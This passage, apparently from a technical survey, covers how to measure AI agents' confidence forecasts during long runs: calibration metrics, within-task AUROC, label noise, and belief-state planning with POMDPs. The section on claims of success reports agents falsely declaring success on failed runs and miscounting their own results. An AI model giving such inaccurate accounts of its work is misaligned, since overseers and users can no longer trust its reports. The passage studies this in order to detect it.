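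Part of the difficulty may be that these forecasts depend on the model's general impression of the task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that used only fixed properties of the task and reached an AUROC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified. A separate model trained on past outcomes can apparently learn to judge a task's difficulty much better than an agent does when asked.

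### Claims of success

A finished transcript is poor evidence of success because it usually ends with the agent saying that it has done the job. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs on τ²-bench. The agent falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of failed runs in the domains where only the agent has tools, but in 3% of failed telecom runs. On AppWorld, a set of tasks that span simulated apps, the rate was 75.8% for coding agents that explicitly reported a result.

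Other models were bad at spotting these false claims. Advani tried five judge models with five prompts, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 on τ²-bench, even with the full task specification. The judges seemed to rely on confident closing language instead of checking whether anything had changed. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. Unlike the judges, it was trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, which is another reason to collect labels where possible.

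The problem also occurs outside benchmarks. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 sessions with coding agents, where inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misaligned episodes.

### Results on late-2026 models

Newer models are still miscalibrated, but they no longer all overrate themselves. *AgentTime* (2026) compares agents' estimates of their own scores with their results on hidden tests in ProgramBench, a set of programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 points on average, and their estimates correlated only weakly with their results. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overestimated. Claude Opus 5 mostly underestimated, typically by more than 10 points. On one project, though, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both recognised that the work had gone badly but still estimated scores of around 70%,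 when the true scores were 7% and 14.5%. The agents were estimating a test score, not the probability of success, so these results aren't directly comparable with the coding results above.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked three open models to estimate their probability of success from the task description alone. On two sets of command-line tasks, the large model GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 and 15 points, while two models with 9 billion parameters were overconfident by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both forecast 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. GLM-5.2's Brier score on the easier set was 0.21, close to the 0.20 from always predicting its success rate of 72.8%, so its forecasts were not obviously informative, though they were much less misleading than those of the small models.

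Better prompting may help a little. Chen and colleagues searched for a better harness, meaning the prompts and code around the model, for GPT-5.5. On tasks from the same family, this improved the Brier score of the model's estimates of task feasibility by 0.048. The improvement was similar on independent tasks, but the interval included zero.

A stricter test is to judge several runs of the same task, where knowing that the task is hard can't help. Suvarna and colleagues made 32 runs of each task with Qwen3.5-9B, asked a model to score every run, and kept the one with the highest score. On the easier set, choosing a run at random gave a success rate of 42.0%, and a perfect choice would have given 85.0%. Choosing by Qwen3.5-9B's own scores gave 54.2%, and choosing by GLM-5.2's scores gave 64.6%. The scores therefore contained information about individual runs, but even GLM-5.2's achieved only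 about half of the possible gain over random choice.

Judges that report mistakes more readily can have the opposite fault and flag successful runs. *Executable Prefix Values* reports that GPT-6 judges, asked to find the mistake in a run, answered "no mistake" for only 1 of 47 failed runs, compared with 11 for GPT-5.5. But they also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. Some of those may have been real mistakes that the agent later repaired. If so, the judges identified those steps correctly, but it would still be wrong to take their reports as a sign that the run failed.

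## Testing a confidence estimate on long runs

A forecast made during a run is useful only if it is accurate early enough to act on. To test this, a developer records several forecasts per run and compares each with the run's final outcome. The procedure below mostly follows a protocol from Lin and colleagues, with additions from studies of repeated agent runs on the same tasks.

### Fix the label, the checkpoints and the question

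The developer should define success before looking at any forecasts, because borderline cases can change the result. When Lin and colleagues tested an agent on 300 HotpotQA questions, 12 runs ended without an answer. They counted these as failures, which gave a success rate of 65.7%. Excluding those runs would have raised it to 68.4%.

The developer then chooses checkpoints, the steps at which to record a forecast, by a rule that doesn't depend on the forecasts, such as every step, or every fifth step on long runs. If the developer recorded a forecast only when the agent expressed doubt, the test would miss the runs that failed while the agent stayed confident.

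To measure run confidence, the question put to the agent must be about the whole task. At each step, the HotpotQA agent stated its confidence in the current action and, separately, its run confidence, which was the probability that its final answer would be correct.

The developer should also report how many forecasts are missing. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* replaces each missing or unreadable forecast with 0.5. In its WebShop test on recorded runs, the untrained agent gave a readable forecast only 8% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.502. After training with a Brier reward, the agent always gave a readable forecast and had an AUROC of 0.864. Part of this gain may come from learning the format.

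### Score calibration at each step

Trajectory-checkpoint ECE (TC-ECE) applies the usual ECE formula to all the forecasts from all the runs, pairing each forecast with the final outcome of its run:

TC-ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |success rate in bin m − mean forecast in bin m|

Here n is the total number of forecasts and nₘ the number in bin m. A run with 50 checkpoints counts 50 times as much as a run with one, so Lin and colleagues also report a version that gives every run equal weight. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) instead reduces each run to its last, mean or lowest step confidence before computing ECE. This also weights runs equally, but it can't show which steps had inaccurate forecasts.

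TC-ECE can hide errors too, because it pools all the steps. The signed gap keeps the steps separate:

g(t) = mean forecast at step t − success rate of the runs that reach step t

A positive gap means overconfidence, and a negative gap means underconfidence.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and always forecasts a 0.5 chance of success. All 100 runs reach step 1, and 60 of them eventually succeed, so the gap between forecast and success rate is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Only 50 runs reach step 10, and 15 of those succeed, so the gap is 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. Pooling these two checkpoints gives 150 forecasts, of which 60 + 15 = 75 belong to successful runs. The pooled success rate is therefore 0.5 and TC-ECE is 0, even though the forecasts are too low at step 1 and too high at step 10.

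The result was similar on HotpotQA, where the agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and could take at most six steps. Its 954 forecasts had a TC-ECE of 0.125 (95% interval 0.102 to 0.165).

| Step | Runs | Success rate | Mean forecast | Signed gap | Gap after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.657 | 0.490 | −0.166 | −0.072 |
| 2 | 299 | 0.659 | 0.634 | −0.025 | −0.027 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.680 | 0.842 | +0.163 | +0.014 |
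| 4 | 55 | 0.345 | 0.624 | +0.278 | +0.263 |
| 5 | 29 | 0.276 | 0.559 | +0.283 | +0.316 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.133 | 0.453 | +0.320 | +0.414 |

Across all 954 forecasts, the mean was about 0.64 and the success rate was about 0.63, so the errors nearly cancelled out. The agent became less confident after step 3, but the success rate of the remaining runs fell faster.

The last column shows the gaps after isotonic regression, which replaces each forecast with the success rate of similar forecasts while keeping their order. This reduced TC-ECE to 0.028, close to the ideal of zero, but left large gaps at steps 4 to 6. The regression used one correction for all steps, and most of the data came from the first three.

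The worst ECE at any single step does not reliably detect this drift. ECE tends to be too high in small groups because chance gaps in either direction count as error. With 15 runs that each have a 50% chance of success, a perfect forecast would still show an average gap of about 0.10. Lin and colleagues simulated perfectly calibrated forecasts with the same number of runs at each step. In these simulations, the worst step's ECE was typically 2.2 times the pooled value, with a 95% range from 1.1 to 5.0. The agent's ratio of 2.3 was therefore unremarkable, even though its signed gap changed by almost 0.5 between the first step and the last. After recalibration the ratio was 9.3, well above the range expected by chance.

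### Compare with the step number

An agent's forecast should contain more information than the number of steps taken so far. To check this, Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on one part of the runs to predict success from the step number alone, then tested it on the rest.

| Forecast | TC-ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's forecast | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| Agent's forecast, recalibrated | 0.028 | 0.229 | 0.588 |
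| Product of step confidences | 0.084 | 0.226 | 0.630 |
| Step number | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |
| Step number and final length | 0.097 | 0.204 | 0.645 |

The step-number baseline was better calibrated than the agent but had almost no discrimination. Always forecasting the average success rate of 0.626 would give a Brier score of 0.234. The baseline did only slightly better than this constant forecast, and the agent did worse.

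The baseline gives every run at the same step the same score, so even its AUROC of 0.562 overstates how well it separates successful runs from failed ones. In the earlier example, a baseline that forecasts 0.6 at step 1 and 0.3 at step 10 has a pooled AUROC of 0.63, because a larger share of the forecasts at step 1 than at step 10 belong to successful runs. Its AUROC among runs at the same step is 0.5.

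More labelled runs improved calibration but not discrimination. With 25 labelled runs, recalibration and the step-number baseline each had a lower TC-ECE than the agent's raw confidence in about three-quarters of repeated splits. With 200, they almost always did. The step-number baseline's AUROC stayed near 0.56 regardless of the number of labelled runs.

Lin and colleagues then gave the same questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was more accurate (71.7% success rate) but worse calibrated (TC-ECE 0.248). It was overconfident at every step, with a signed gap of +0.245 over early checkpoints and +0.608 over late ones, though there were only 13 late checkpoints. Its runs averaged 2.7 steps, so the step number was nearly useless for ranking them (AUROC 0.495), and the agent's forecast ranked them better.

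### Resample whole runs

All the forecasts in one run share the same outcome, so they are not independent. Suppose a developer has 40 runs of 50 steps each, with one forecast per step, and half of the runs succeed. If all 2,000 forecasts were independent, the standard error of the success rate would be 0.011. With only 40 independent outcomes, it is 0.079.

A bootstrap should draw whole runs with replacement and recompute the scores each time. If the agent attempted each task several times, the bootstrap should draw whole tasks instead. It should also refit any fitted estimator on every draw. For the step-number baseline on HotpotQA, refitting widened the 95% interval for TC-ECE from 0.038–0.083 to 0.025–0.127. To compare two estimators, the developer should calculate their difference on each draw rather than check whether their separate intervals overlap.

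Testing several metrics and estimators also makes chance findings more likely. The Holm correction compensates by setting stricter thresholds for smaller p-values. With 12 comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/12 (about 0.004), the next below 0.05/11, and so on until one misses its threshold.

Lin and colleagues made 12 comparisons with the step-number baseline on the original HotpotQA runs. Five had 95% intervals that excluded zero, but only two remained significant after the correction. In those two, the product of step confidences and the baseline that was also given the final length each had a higher AUROC than the step number. The agent's own forecast had a better AUROC than the step number (by 0.045 on average over the bootstrap draws) and a worse Brier score (by 0.020), but neither difference was significant after the correction. In the Gemini comparison, the agent's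 forecast again had a better AUROC and a worse Brier score than the step number, and both differences remained significant after correction.

### Repeat the test on longer runs

More than two-thirds of the original HotpotQA runs had exactly three steps, so they provide little evidence about long tasks. Lin and colleagues repeated the test on 512 ALFWorld runs by Qwen3.5-9B and 416 by Llama-3.1-8B, each up to 50 steps long. They also used these runs to measure dependence between steps. Each cell in the last three rows gives the agent's score, followed by the step-number baseline's.

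| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Signed gap, steps 1–10 | −0.117 | +0.301 |
| Signed gap, steps 41–50 | +0.420 | +0.832 |
| TC-ECE | 0.209 / 0.021 | 0.650 / 0.009 |
| Brier score | 0.300 / 0.168 | 0.595 / 0.089 |
| AUROC | 0.533 / 0.755 | 0.293 / 0.768 |

Both agents were much too confident late in the run. Llama's late gap was +0.832, so its average forecast was at least 0.83 and at most 17% of the remaining runs succeeded. The step number scored better than the agent's forecast on all three metrics for both models, and all six differences remained significant after correction.

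The step number is informative here partly because harder tasks take more steps. The agent using Qwen averaged 16 steps and succeeded 97% of the time on the easiest type of task, compared with 46 steps and 14% on the hardest.

Recalibrating Llama's forecasts reduced TC-ECE to less than 0.001 but left an AUROC of 0.498, which is no better than chance. The method had replaced almost every forecast with the average success rate of 0.11. A developer who looked only at TC-ECE would have ranked these forecasts first.

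Llama's original AUROC of 0.293 suggests that its forecasts ranked runs backwards, but pooling all steps may also explain the low score. Llama's average forecast rose from about 0.6 early in the run to at least 0.83 late, when most of the remaining runs were failing. This could push the pooled AUROC below 0.5 even if the forecasts ranked the runs correctly at every step. Calculating AUROC among runs at the same step would show whether the forecasts ranked them backwards.

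### Separate difficult tasks from failing runs

A high AUROC may show only that an estimator separates easy tasks from difficult ones. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* illustrates this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every run its task's overall success rate has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs, but it doesn't distinguish failed attempts from successful ones within either task.

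Within-task AUROC compares only successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model. Let w be the share of success–failure pairs that meet this condition. Then:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × AUROC over all other pairs

In large benchmarks w is tiny, at most 0.07% in the collections the paper examined, so within-task AUROC barely affects the pooled figure. The table shows how well classifiers predicted failure from the first few turns of coding runs by three Llama models. The last row instead uses only each model's failure rate on each task.

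| Turns used | Runs | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,929 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 77,951 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 63,657 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 35,554 | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| None | 80,036 | 0.945 | 0.500 |

On 67,074 coding runs by a larger Qwen model, within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 through the first 20 turns, while pooled AUROC was about 0.67. The problem also occurs outside coding. Across 10,832 runs on τ²-bench, scoring each run only by its task's failure rate could give pooled AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.98 in each domain. These figures are upper limits because each failure rate includes the run being scored.

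The same distinction between pooled and within-task AUROC matters when judging whether training helps an agent forecast its own success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* describes agents trained on ALFWorld with four versions of a reward for accurate forecasts. Over the first three steps, pooled AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. But within-task AUROC did not improve detectably, and none of the agents met the study's preset within-task criterion. The agents had mainly become better at recognising which tasks they would fail. The within-task comparisons used only 7 to 13 tasks, so they could have missed a modest improvement. In TextWorld, another environment, within-task AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.070 (95% interval 0.010 to 0.130).

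Training also reduced the ALFWorld agent's ECE from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, but this mostly reflects a lower average forecast. Failed runs have more steps, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs. A constant forecast of 0.057 would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054, so their forecasts were at best slightly better than the constant one.

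The strictest comparison in this study is between runs of the same task at the same step, which controls for task difficulty and step number. Training made no detectable difference on that measure.

### Check how early the forecast becomes useful

On long research tasks, a forecast may become informative only when the agent has finished. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could search the web and read pages, with up to 80 tool calls per run. Five models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters answered 646 questions from three benchmarks, with eight runs per question.

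The agents' stated confidence at the last step had a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, no signal had an AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway figure only from 0.60 to 0.62, and classifiers that combined stated confidence with token scores did no better than stated confidence alone. Despite the high AUROC at the last step, the agents could still be overconfident there.

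Li and colleagues suggest that early forecasts are weak because agents often abandon one line of search for another. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, 87% of runs included at least one explicit change of direction, and the average was 8.5. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 before the last change and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. This supports their explanation, but the correlation could also rise simply because the run is nearing its end. A live monitor also can't identify the last change of direction when it happens.

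These results have further limits. The analysis includes only runs of at least 11 steps. It also measures progress as a fraction of the final length, so an agent couldn't tell during the run that it was halfway. The tasks end in an answer, which the agent can assess before submitting it, but an agent that changes bookings may have caused harm well before its last step.

### Keep the final length out and count the survivors

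The final length of a run can reveal its outcome. On HotpotQA, 77% of three-step runs succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. Adding the final length to the step-number baseline improved its Brier score from 0.228 to 0.204 and its AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645, but a monitor would not know the final length during a run. The leak was much stronger for Qwen on ALFWorld, where failed runs tended to continue towards the 50-step limit. Adding the final length there lowered the baseline's Brier score of 0.168 by about 0.165.

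Dividing runs into percentages of their final length causes the same leak, though less obviously. A three-step run has its first checkpoint 33% of the way through, so it has none in the first quarter. On HotpotQA, the first quarter contained only the first checkpoints of the 55 runs that lasted at least four steps, and only 35% of those runs succeeded. The agent therefore looked overconfident in the first quarter, although it was underconfident at step 1 across all 300 runs. Checkpoints at fixed step numbers avoid this problem.

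Testing at fixed steps still leaves fewer runs at later steps. At step 6 on HotpotQA, 2 of 15 runs succeeded, so the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 4% to 38%. The mean forecast was 45.3%, above this range, so 15 runs are enough to suggest overconfidence but not to measure it precisely. Lin and colleagues calculated stepwise ECE only for steps with at least 30 forecasts, which excluded steps 5 and 6, where the signed gaps were largest. A developer should report the signed gap and the number of runs even for steps with too little data for ECE.

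Scores may also change from one step to the next because some runs have ended. To control for this, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* also follows a fixed group of runs that all last at least ten turns. This makes the early steps comparable, but the results apply only to runs at least that long.

### Allow for label noise and automatic stopping

Errors in the success labels can make a good forecast look bad. Suppose a grader mislabels 10% of runs at random. It will mark 82% of the runs with a calibrated forecast of 0.9 as successful (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so the forecast will look overconfident by 8 points. A calibrated forecast of 0.1 will look underconfident by the same amount. If half of the runs succeed, these errors also lower the measured AUROC from a true value of 0.80 to 0.74.

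A simulated user can also make a run fail through no fault of the agent. Barres and colleagues found critical simulator errors in 6% of telecoms conversations. If such errors ruined 6% of the runs that would otherwise succeed, a 90% success rate would fall to about 85%. Bouchard and Chauhan ran their simulator at temperature 0, which makes its replies more repeatable but doesn't remove systematic mistakes.

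Label errors that depend on the agent's confidence can make a bad forecast look good. A judge model that is biased toward confident closing messages will mark some confident failures as successes. The developer should have people check a sample of the labels, including labels for runs where the forecast and the grade agree.

An estimator that stops runs distorts its own test, just as it distorts the data for refitting, because the stopped runs have no observed outcome. Counting them as failures would make every alarm correct by definition. The simplest remedy is to let all runs finish during the test and record which ones the estimator would have stopped, and when. If that is too risky, the developer can again let a random share of the flagged runs finish. If a fifth of them continue, each run that continues gets a weight of five in the analysis.

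### What benchmarks supply

A developer can test forecasts made during a run using the final outcome, without a label for every step, if they have the full record of each run. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld supply tasks and ways to grade them, but Lin and colleagues note that most benchmarks publish overall scores instead of the runs. When the runs aren't published, a developer must collect them, which Zhang and colleagues describe as slow and costly. Test sets for conversational agents, such as τ²-bench, are also small.

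Within-task tests require repeated attempts, which some large public collections include. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* uses four of these collections. The last column shows how many combinations of model and task had at least one success and one failure.

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Mixed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | 22% |
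| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | 28% |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 22% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 10,000 | 500 | 35% and 41% |

Most combinations have only one kind of outcome, so they can't contribute to within-task AUROC. LiveClawBench covers ten domains and 17 models, while the other three collections contain coding tasks. Latent Programming Horizons also records the exact tokens that its two open models read, so a developer can replay a run and examine the model's hidden states.

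Benchmarks made for agent uncertainty each cover part of the problem. CAR-bench tests whether tool-using agents are consistent and recognise their limits, and another benchmark tests whether robots decline to act when they should. MIRAGE-Bench identifies where hallucinations arise but doesn't test whether a confidence score could have predicted them. URAG measures how retrieval affects uncertainty, but its runs are short.

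In a literature search that ended on 9 July 2026, Lin and colleagues found no public collection of agent runs that covered several domains and had a common protocol for comparing confidence estimates for whole runs. They released their own HotpotQA and ALFWorld runs, but these cover only two kinds of task, and the Gemini runs were short.

Recorded outcomes also can't show whether acting on a forecast would have helped. If an agent continued at a forecast of 0.4 and failed, the developer can't tell from the record whether asking the customer a question at that point would have prevented the failure. To find out, the developer needs runs in which someone intervened, preferably at random so that they can be compared with similar runs that continued.

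## Planning with an explicit belief about the hidden state

A forecast of 0.4 is a reason for an agent to stop and gather information, but it doesn't show which information the agent needs. To choose between questions, the agent can keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible set of hidden facts, and take the action with the highest expected value under that belief.

### The partially observable Markov decision process

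The standard model of this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) took from operations research in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. A POMDP has six main parts:

- **States**, the possible conditions of the world, which the agent can't see directly.
- **Actions**, such as looking up a booking or asking a question.
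- **Observations**, such as a database reply.
- **Transition probabilities**, T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a changes state s into s′.
- **Observation probabilities**, Z(o | s′, a), the chance of observing o after action a if the new state is s′.
- **Rewards**, R(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s.

It also needs a starting belief and, for long tasks, a discount on later rewards. The belief after step t is bₜ(s) = P(s | hₜ), the probability of state s given the history. If T and Z are correct, this belief is a sufficient summary of the history, so the agent can't choose a better action by also using the transcript. For example, two agents may read the fare rules and look up the booking in different orders. If they end up with the same belief, the same next action is best for both.

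Run confidence is an average over the belief. In the earlier example of an unreliable database, the run confidence of 0.865 was an average over two hidden states, "record right" and "record wrong". We can tell from the belief that checking the record would help, but not from the average alone.

### One Bayes update

Suppose a household robot believes that a cup is in cabinet A with probability 0.5. If the cup is there, a look finds it 80% of the time. If it isn't, the robot falsely reports it 10% of the time. The robot looks and sees nothing. By Bayes' rule:

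P(in A | nothing seen) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.10 / 0.55 ≈ 0.18

If the robot had reported the cup, the belief would have risen to 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89. If the robot looks a second time and again finds nothing, the belief falls from 0.18 to about 0.05, provided the errors in the two looks are independent.

The general update has two steps. The first predicts how the action changes the state, and the second corrects the prediction using the observation:

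b̄ₜ(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, aₜ) × bₜ₋₁(s)

bₜ(s′) = Z(oₜ | s′, aₜ) × b̄ₜ(s′) / Σₛ″ Z(oₜ | s″, aₜ) × b̄ₜ(s″)

The prediction step made no difference above because nobody moved the cup. If there is a 10% chance that someone moves it into or out of the cabinet before the second look, the prediction step raises the belief from 0.18 to 0.25, and the second empty look lowers it to 0.07. The step is easy to forget. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) reports that an earlier version of its algorithm left it out, an omission that gives wrong beliefs whenever the state can change.

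### What a question is worth

Suppose the airline cancels a flight and the customer writes, "Please sort this out." The agent believes that she wants a refund with probability 0.7 and a new flight with probability 0.3. The right action is worth 10, the wrong one is worth −20, and asking her costs 1. If her answer settles the matter, the options are worth:

- refund now: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- rebook now: 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −11
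- ask, then act: 10 − 1 = 9

The value of information is the expected value of the best action after the answer, minus the value of the best action now. Here it is 10 − 1 = 9, and asking costs 1, so the agent gains 8 by asking. It should skip the question only if it gives one option a probability above 29/30, or about 0.97. A less reliable answer is worth less. If the agent misreads the reply 10% of the time, the expected payoff from asking, after its cost, is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 6.

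Expected information gain instead measures a question by how much the answer reduces entropy on average. Before the robot looks, the entropy is 1 bit. Afterward, it is 0.68 bits if the robot sees nothing and 0.50 bits if it reports the cup. The average, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.60 bits, so the expected gain is 0.40 bits. Asking the customer whether she wants a refund has an expected gain of 0.88 bits.

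Information gain can be computed without rewards, but it can favour questions that hardly matter. Suppose the agent also doesn't know which of four equally likely seats the customer prefers. Asking would gain 2 bits, more than the question about the refund. But if the right seat is worth only 1 and the others nothing, knowing her preference raises the expected value from 0.25 to 1, and this gain of 0.75 is smaller than the penalty for asking.

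### Where language-model agents keep their beliefs

Classical planners take T and Z as given. Lin and colleagues point out that language-model agents usually have neither, and may also be wrong about their own reasoning, a kind of uncertainty that POMDPs don't normally include. The classical guarantees therefore don't necessarily apply to these agents.

Most agents keep no explicit belief about the hidden state. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes the common ReAct design, in which the program appends every action and observation to a transcript and the model has to infer the state each time it chooses an action. Chattopadhayay and Halder object that two transcripts supporting the same belief can lead the model to different actions because their wording or order differs.

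A simple alternative is to have the model write down its belief. In *ABBEL* (2025), the agent chooses an action using only the instructions and its written belief. It then updates the belief with the new observation, and the program discards the old text. *PABU* (2026) trains a model to make a similar update. These "belief bottlenecks" keep the prompt short, but the agent can't recover a fact that it leaves out of the summary. The summary may also leave out uncertainty. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticises agent memories for storing one conclusion drawn from noisy evidence as if it were true. For example, if there is a 0.3 chance that a customer doesn't want a refund but the agent writes "the customer wants a refund", it no longer has a reason to ask her.

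Other systems store the belief as numbers outside the transcript. A model can list hypotheses and give each a weight, or estimate how likely an observation would be under each hypothesis. Ordinary code updates the belief and searches for the best action.

### Uncertainty of Thoughts

An early system of this kind chooses questions by information gain. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (UoT), start with a set of possibilities, such as the faults a device might have, and repeat these steps:

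1. The model proposes several yes-or-no questions.
2. For each question, the model sorts the remaining possibilities into those that would give a "yes" and those that would give a "no".
3. It proposes follow-up questions for each answer and sorts again, which builds a tree of imagined conversations up to three questions deep.
4. The program scores every question in the tree by its expected information gain and averages the totals back to the first question.
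5. The agent asks the question with the highest average and removes the possibilities that the real answer rules out.

If each possibility fixes the answer, the information gain depends only on the probabilities of the two answers:

gain = −p(yes) log p(yes) − p(no) log p(no)

With eight equally likely faults, a question that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, while one that checks for a single fault gives 0.54 bits on average. Hu and colleagues divide this information gain by 1 + |p(yes) − p(no)| / λ, which penalises uneven splits further. With λ = 1, the single-fault question's score falls to 0.31.

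At each imagined turn, UoT averages over the follow-up questions as if the agent would choose one at random. The agent will actually choose the best one, so UoT can undervalue a question that leads to one excellent follow-up.

Hu and colleagues tested UoT on guessing games, simplified medical diagnosis and technical troubleshooting, with GPT-4 standing in for the person who answers questions. The table shows success rates when GPT-4 also asked the questions, either choosing them directly or using UoT. In the last two columns, the agent began with a complete list of the possibilities.

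| Task | Direct, no list | UoT, no list | Direct, with list | UoT, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Questions, common items | 48.6% | 55.3% | 50.5% | 71.2% |
| 20 Questions, wider range of items | 16.5% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 37.5% |
| Diagnosis (DX) | 44.2% | 49.1% | 91.3% | 97.0% |
| Diagnosis (MedDG) | 45.7% | 67.4% | 72.3% | 88.0% |
| Troubleshooting | 38.4% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 67.3% |

On average, UoT added 10 points without the list and about 15 with it. Giving the list to the agent that asked directly added 19 points, so knowing the possibilities helped more than planning the questions. The DX dataset has only five diseases, which explains the very high scores in its last two columns.

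Extra computation doesn't fully explain the planning gain. Hu and colleagues also tested a tree search that relies on the model's own ratings and uses a similar number of tokens, about 9,000. It succeeded on 86.7% of the diagnosis tasks, compared with 92.5% for UoT. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may ask better questions unaided.

UoT cannot represent weak evidence. It starts with equal probabilities and treats each answer as decisive, so in the cabinet example it would lower the belief from 0.5 to 0 instead of 0.18. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a patient without a fever may still have COVID-19. Even a small error rate matters over a long conversation. If each answer has an independent 3% chance of removing the true possibility, ten answers will remove it 26% of the time.

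### Tru-POMDP

A household robot often faces several kinds of uncertainty at once. If told to "prepare the kitchen for a party", it has to guess which objects the person wants, where they should go and which closed cupboards they are in now. *Tru-POMDP* (Tang, He et al., 2025) asks GPT-4.1 about each in turn. The model suggests sets of objects, a destination for each object, and likely current locations, with confidence scores for the sets and the current locations. Multiplying the scores along a chain of guesses gives the weight of one complete hypothesis, called a particle.

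After each action, Tru-POMDP updates every particle and removes those that contradict what the robot sees. If the surviving particles hold less than 0.3 of the total weight, it uses the language model to generate new ones and assigns them the weight of the removed particles. Suppose the robot's belief gives a 0.8 probability that a cup is in the cabinet and 0.2 that it is in the drawer, and the robot opens the cabinet and finds it empty. Bayes' rule would raise the drawer's probability to 1. Tru-POMDP instead leaves the existing drawer hypothesis at 0.2 and spreads 0.8 over new hypotheses, which may include the drawer again or a dishwasher that the model hadn't considered. This departs from strict Bayesian updating, but it lets the robot recover from an incomplete list of hypotheses.

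A separate planner then simulates possible actions and observations from the current belief and picks the next action. It estimates the value of states beyond its search with a simple policy that a language model wrote in C++ beforehand, which avoids calling the model thousands of times.

The tests used 300 rearrangement tasks in five simulated kitchens, with up to 29 closed storage areas each. On tasks with three or more target objects, the purely reactive agents ReAct and Reflexion succeeded less than 20% of the time, and more detailed prompts raised this to around 40%. Tru-POMDP did significantly better than all of these agents. Another planner, LLM-MCTS, called the language model throughout its search and exceeded the ten-minute limit on every task.

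Tang and colleagues also removed one component at a time. Keeping only the most likely hypothesis made performance much worse. Asking the model for all its hypotheses in a single query was worse still, apparently because the model hallucinated bad hypotheses, and a distribution over those was less useful than one reasonable guess. The success rate was lowest when they kept the belief but replaced the planner with the language model, which chose the next action based on the weighted hypotheses.

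These experiments do not include noisy evidence. A simulated robot that opens a cabinet always sees exactly what is inside, and its actions never fail. Tang and colleagues say the method extends to noisy observations, but this extension would require likelihoods such as the 80% and 10% in the cabinet example.

### A belief outside the model

The Belief-State Engine of Chattopadhayay and Halder handles noisy observations because its user supplies the transition probabilities T and observation probabilities Z in advance. A program applies the two-step Bayes update, and the language model chooses an action after seeing only the resulting probabilities, not the transcript. Chattopadhayay and Halder tested this on a simulated cyberattack and on Tiger, a classic puzzle in which the agent can listen for a tiger before opening one of two doors. On both tasks, they report higher returns, better-calibrated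 beliefs and more consistent decisions than their baselines, which included an agent that tracked its belief in prose.

Chattopadhayay and Halder also prove that the combined system is a valid policy over beliefs and argue that it inherits the optimality guarantees of POMDP theory. These guarantees mean that an agent with access only to the belief could act optimally, but not that the language model will, since always opening the left door is also a valid policy over beliefs. When a complete model of a small problem is available, a conventional planner can choose the action without a language model.

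*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise specifies the states and updates by hand, in simple text games, to test only whether showing a model the belief helps it decide. An airline could specify a few states this way, such as whether a customer wants a refund or a rebooking, but not everything a customer might want or a tool might do.

### When the belief or the plan is wrong

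Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a state that the agent hasn't listed. If the customer wants travel credit, an agent that considers only a refund and a new flight will divide its whole belief between two wrong answers. One remedy is to reserve some probability, say 0.1, for "something else". If the customer then writes a message that has a probability of 0.02 under either listed option and 0.5 under "something else", the reserved probability rises to 0.05/0.068, or about 0.74, which is a good reason to ask an open question. However, the 0.5 is hard to estimate, because nobody has specified what "something else" is.

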